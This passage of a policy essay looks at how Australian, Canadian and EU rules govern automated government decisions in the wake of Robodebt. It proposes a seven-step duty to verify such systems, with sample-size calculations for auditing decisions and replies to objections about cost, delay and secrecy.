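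In July 2026, Western Australia went further by requiring state agencies to tell people when they use automation in significant decisions, explain the process if asked, and let people request human intervention. According to the WA Government's *Privacy and accountability in automated decision making*, agencies must also assess how to minimise the risk of harm, bias and discrimination.

The federal rule does have penalties. Neely (2026), in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, warns company boards that a policy with missing content can cost up to $66,000, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. On 3 December the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers. A penalty of that size might worry a small company, but a department would only be transferring public money.

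#### Kate Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney MP introduced her bill on automated decision-making on 7 September 2026. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she says it would require transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight of high-risk decisions with the power to override them, and a right to fast review. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would also have to assess risks before automating and give the people affected a meaningful explanation. They generally could not automate discretionary judgements. The Ombudsman would have review and audit functions.

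The bill covers rule-based software as well as AI, and it assigns the audit to someone outside the agency. But a risk assessment is a forecast, which an agency can write without testing any decisions. An official with the power to override a wrong result must also first recognise that it is wrong. The bill was still before parliament in September, and the government was unlikely to support it, according to the Kate Chaney MP summary. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said the department was still consulting on a framework that would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

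#### Canada and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal policy that took effect in 2019, comes closest of these measures to a duty to verify. The official responsible for a program must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. This questionnaire assigns the system to one of four levels according to its likely effects. Before launch, the official must also consult the department's lawyers and test the system and its data for bias and other faults. After launch, the official must monitor the results and update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. Independent experts must review systems at the upper three levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two.

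The directive covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would have applied to a Canadian Robodebt. Its main weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and the department's superiors within the government deal with any breach. If officials mistakenly believe that a rule is lawful, they will repeat the mistake in their answers.

Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits are high-risk. The supplier must manage risks, check the quality of the data, test accuracy and document how the system works. The supplier normally assesses its own compliance, and must do so again after a substantial modification. The agency must keep the system's logs, assign competent people to oversee it, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. A company that breaks these duties can be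 fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent public authorities can be fined.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They will probably not apply to a scheme like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

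### The steps of a complete duty

None of these measures would require an agency to prove, with evidence for each rule, that its system gives lawful and correct results. A duty to prove this would need seven steps.

Every rule in the software needs a legal basis before the system starts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that it go to ministers with any legal advice on that question. The proposal should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law firm, had reviewed the advice and agreed with it. In 2015 this would have put the DSS lawyers' doubts about averaging in front of the cabinet committee. But the requirement covers only advice that exists, so an agency could avoid it by not asking for any. Lawyers should therefore have to give an opinion. They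 should also receive the actual rule and a worked example, because DHS changed its description of the scheme without changing the scheme itself.

The commission also wanted DSS to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it would not. That rule would have barred officials from leaving Clayton Utz's 2018 draft unfinalised without recording a reason.

The agency then has to link each rule to the section of the Act it is based on and to the code that applies it, much as Deloitte recommended for the TCF. Staff need to be able to follow these links both ways, from an amended section to the code and from a disputed decision to the law.

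AUSCL and UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission* (2022), from a computers-and-law society and a university research centre, describes ways to build this link from the start. Drafters could write the legislation and a coded version of it together, and test each against the other. The government could also publish a digital model of its welfare and tax rules, so that anyone could compare an agency's results with it. A model based on the Act's fortnightly calculation would have produced different results from Robodebt, but one based on DHS's guidelines would have reproduced Robodebt's results.

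Before launch, the agency should run the software on real cases with known answers. DHS had plenty of these, because its compliance officers had obtained payroll records in many of their earlier reviews. The department could have averaged the annual figures in a few hundred of those files and compared the resulting debts with the officers' calculations. The old files were the highest-risk ones, so the test would not have given an error rate for the whole scheme, but it would have shown that averaging produced false debts. The test cases should also include people with short jobs, several employers or irregular shifts, because a system that is accurate for steady earners can still be wrong for everyone else.

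Once the system is running, people should check a random sample of its decisions against original evidence.

The agency should repeat the earlier steps whenever the law, the software or a data source changes, and at fixed intervals in case nobody has noticed a change. A single test before launch would not have caught the unlawful payment cancellations under the TCF, because the law changed later. An agency should also repeat the steps before it restarts a suspended system. When DEWR was about to resume some penalties in October 2026, it said that "necessary IT changes" and better training were being put in place (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making. Published test results would have let them judge the repairs.

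People also need a notice they can check. The AUSCL and UNSW Allens Hub submission outlines one for Robodebt. The letter would have listed the annual income the tax office had on record, the benefits the person had received and the amount they were entitled to. It would also have stated that DHS had averaged the income and assumed it was the same throughout the period. Anyone who had worked for only part of the year could have spotted the false assumption. The letter should arrive before the agency makes a final decision and explain how to reply and seek a review. A letter would not help people who had moved, so a failure to reply must not count as proof of a debt.

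Finally, when a systemic error appears, the agency should suspend the rule and correct every similar case, including those of people who never complained. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia stop recovering a debt while a person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. A complete duty would also pause recovery of every other debt based on the same rule. After an adverse tribunal ruling, the agency could have a short deadline to appeal or suspend the rule. Under that deadline, DHS could not have dropped one debt while continuing to average everyone else's income.

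Software can do much of this work, but some steps depend on a judgement that somebody has to own.

| Step | What software can do | What a named official must do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Flag rules that cite no legislation | Decide, on written legal advice, that the law permits the rule |
| Trace from law to code | Store the links and list the rules an amendment affects | Confirm that each link is right |
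| Tests on real cases | Run the cases and report differences | Approve the cases and the evidence for the right answers |
| Random sample | Draw the cases and gather the records | Decide each case afresh |
| Re-verification | Detect changes in the law, code or data | Decide whether the system may continue |
| Notice | Fill in the figures and reasons | Approve the wording and answer disputes |
| Suspension and correction | Halt the process and search for similar cases | Order the halt and decide who is owed a remedy |

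A language model could also help with the legal question by comparing each rule with the Act and listing possible conflicts. The list would be worth reading, but a failure to find a conflict should not count as legal advice that a rule is lawful, because the model may have learned the agency's own interpretation of the Act.

The record should name the official because otherwise each team can leave the responsibility to another. DEWR's policy staff and lawyers each assumed the other understood how the TCF software worked. The official who signs the legal step should not also be responsible for delivering the savings. At DHS, the people who most wanted the scheme to go ahead were also describing it to the lawyers and ministers.

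### How many decisions to check

The size of a random sample depends on how rare an error the agency wants to find. Let *p* be the proportion of decisions that are wrong and *n* the number of cases in the sample. Each case has a probability of 1 − *p* of being correct, so the probability that the sample contains no errors at all is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To have at least a 95 per cent chance of including an error, this probability must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

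*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, the right-hand side is about 298.07, so the agency must round up to 299 cases.

| Proportion of decisions that are wrong | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula does not include the number of decisions the agency makes. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, 299 cases are enough whether a program makes 20,000 decisions a week or 20,000 a year.

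Even if auditors find no errors in 299 cases, they can be reasonably confident only that fewer than 1 per cent of decisions are wrong. A program that makes 20,000 decisions a week could still be making nearly 200 wrong ones each week.

A sample can also miss an error confined to a rare kind of decision. Suppose one decision in a thousand is a cancellation and every cancellation is unlawful. A random sample of 299 decisions has only about a 26 per cent chance of including a cancellation. The agency should therefore sample each type of decision separately, and check more of the decisions that can leave someone without money.

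The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only a proportion *c* of errors, the probability that they report none becomes

(1 − *cp*)^*n*.

Auditors who notice half the errors would need to check 598 cases instead of 299. If auditors apply the same wrong rule as the software, they will report none of the errors that rule causes (*c* = 0), however many cases they check.

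If DHS had audited 299 randomly chosen Robodebt debts, about 209 would have rested wholly or partly on averaging, as about 70 per cent of the program's debts did. Auditors following DHS's guidelines would have accepted all 209. If they had found no mistakes of any other kind, they could have reported with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the program's debts were wrong.

A larger sample would only have made the false result look more precise. The auditors needed to ask the employer for payroll records, which would have exposed false amounts. They also needed to compare the method with the Social Security Act instead of the guidelines. This would have shown that the method had no legal basis, even when it happened to produce the right amount.

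### Objections to a duty to verify

Agencies are likely to object first to the cost. Sampling is cheap for programs of this size. If an auditor spent three hours on each of 299 cases, the work would take about 900 hours, and repeating it every quarter would occupy about two full-time officers. Obtaining payroll records could take longer, but the sample does not have to grow with the program. Linking old software to the law would cost more. The TCF had more than 370 business rules, and if a lawyer and a programmer each spent a day on every rule, they would need well over a year and a half. If an agency cannot afford this work, it has a good reason to stop using software to impose penalties, because it cannot establish why the software imposes them.

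Chaney accepts that a duty could burden government, and suggests lighter requirements for low-risk uses. This is sensible for a program that reminds people about appointments. But an agency should judge risk by a rule's total effect, not its effect on one person.

Delay is a stronger objection, because people may be waiting for money or care that automation would bring sooner. To limit delay, the duty could let an agency use software to approve straightforward claims after basic tests and send the rest to an officer. But the agency should complete all the steps before software can refuse a claim, stop a payment or demand money back. Robodebt had no comparable urgency, since many of the supposed overpayments were years old.

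Agencies also argue for secrecy, either because a supplier owns the software or because people might use the details to cheat. Chaney allows exceptions for both reasons but wants to keep them to a minimum. In her survey of constituents, nearly 85 per cent supported telling people that a decision was automated, while nearly 65 per cent supported publishing how the systems work. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so the survey does not measure national opinion.

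If an agency published the exact combination of signs that triggers a fraud investigation, some people would avoid those signs. It can keep such details from the public and show them to an independent auditor. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the method for calculating an entitlement or a debt, which is supposed to follow from a public law. Commercial secrecy is also a weak excuse for hiding that method. The AUSCL and UNSW Allens Hub submission argues that government should avoid systems whose results nobody can explain, including simple rule-based ones that a supplier keeps confidential. When an agency buys software, it can make access for auditors a condition of the contract.

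The hardest objection to answer is that verification would turn into box-ticking. The 2015 cabinet process required DHS to declare whether its proposal needed legislation, and DHS wrongly said it did not. An official who would sign that declaration might also wrongly certify that every rule had a legal basis.

Some of the steps are harder to fake than a declaration. An outside body can draw the sample itself and obtain payroll records directly from employers. It can also slip cases with known errors into the audit and publish how many the agency's auditors found. A notice that sets out the calculation lets each recipient check it. Legal advice is easier to manipulate because officials can choose the question and the lawyer. Publishing the advice would let outsiders challenge it, but governments usually keep their legal advice confidential, and lawyers may write more cautiously if they expect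 it to be published.

The duty also needs a consequence that applies even without proof of dishonesty. If an agency cannot produce the required evidence for a rule, a tribunal could treat every debt based on that rule as unproven until it does. This would put the burden of proof back on the agency for all these debts, including those of people who never appealed. It would also give officials who want quick savings a reason to verify the rule first, since they could not collect the money otherwise.
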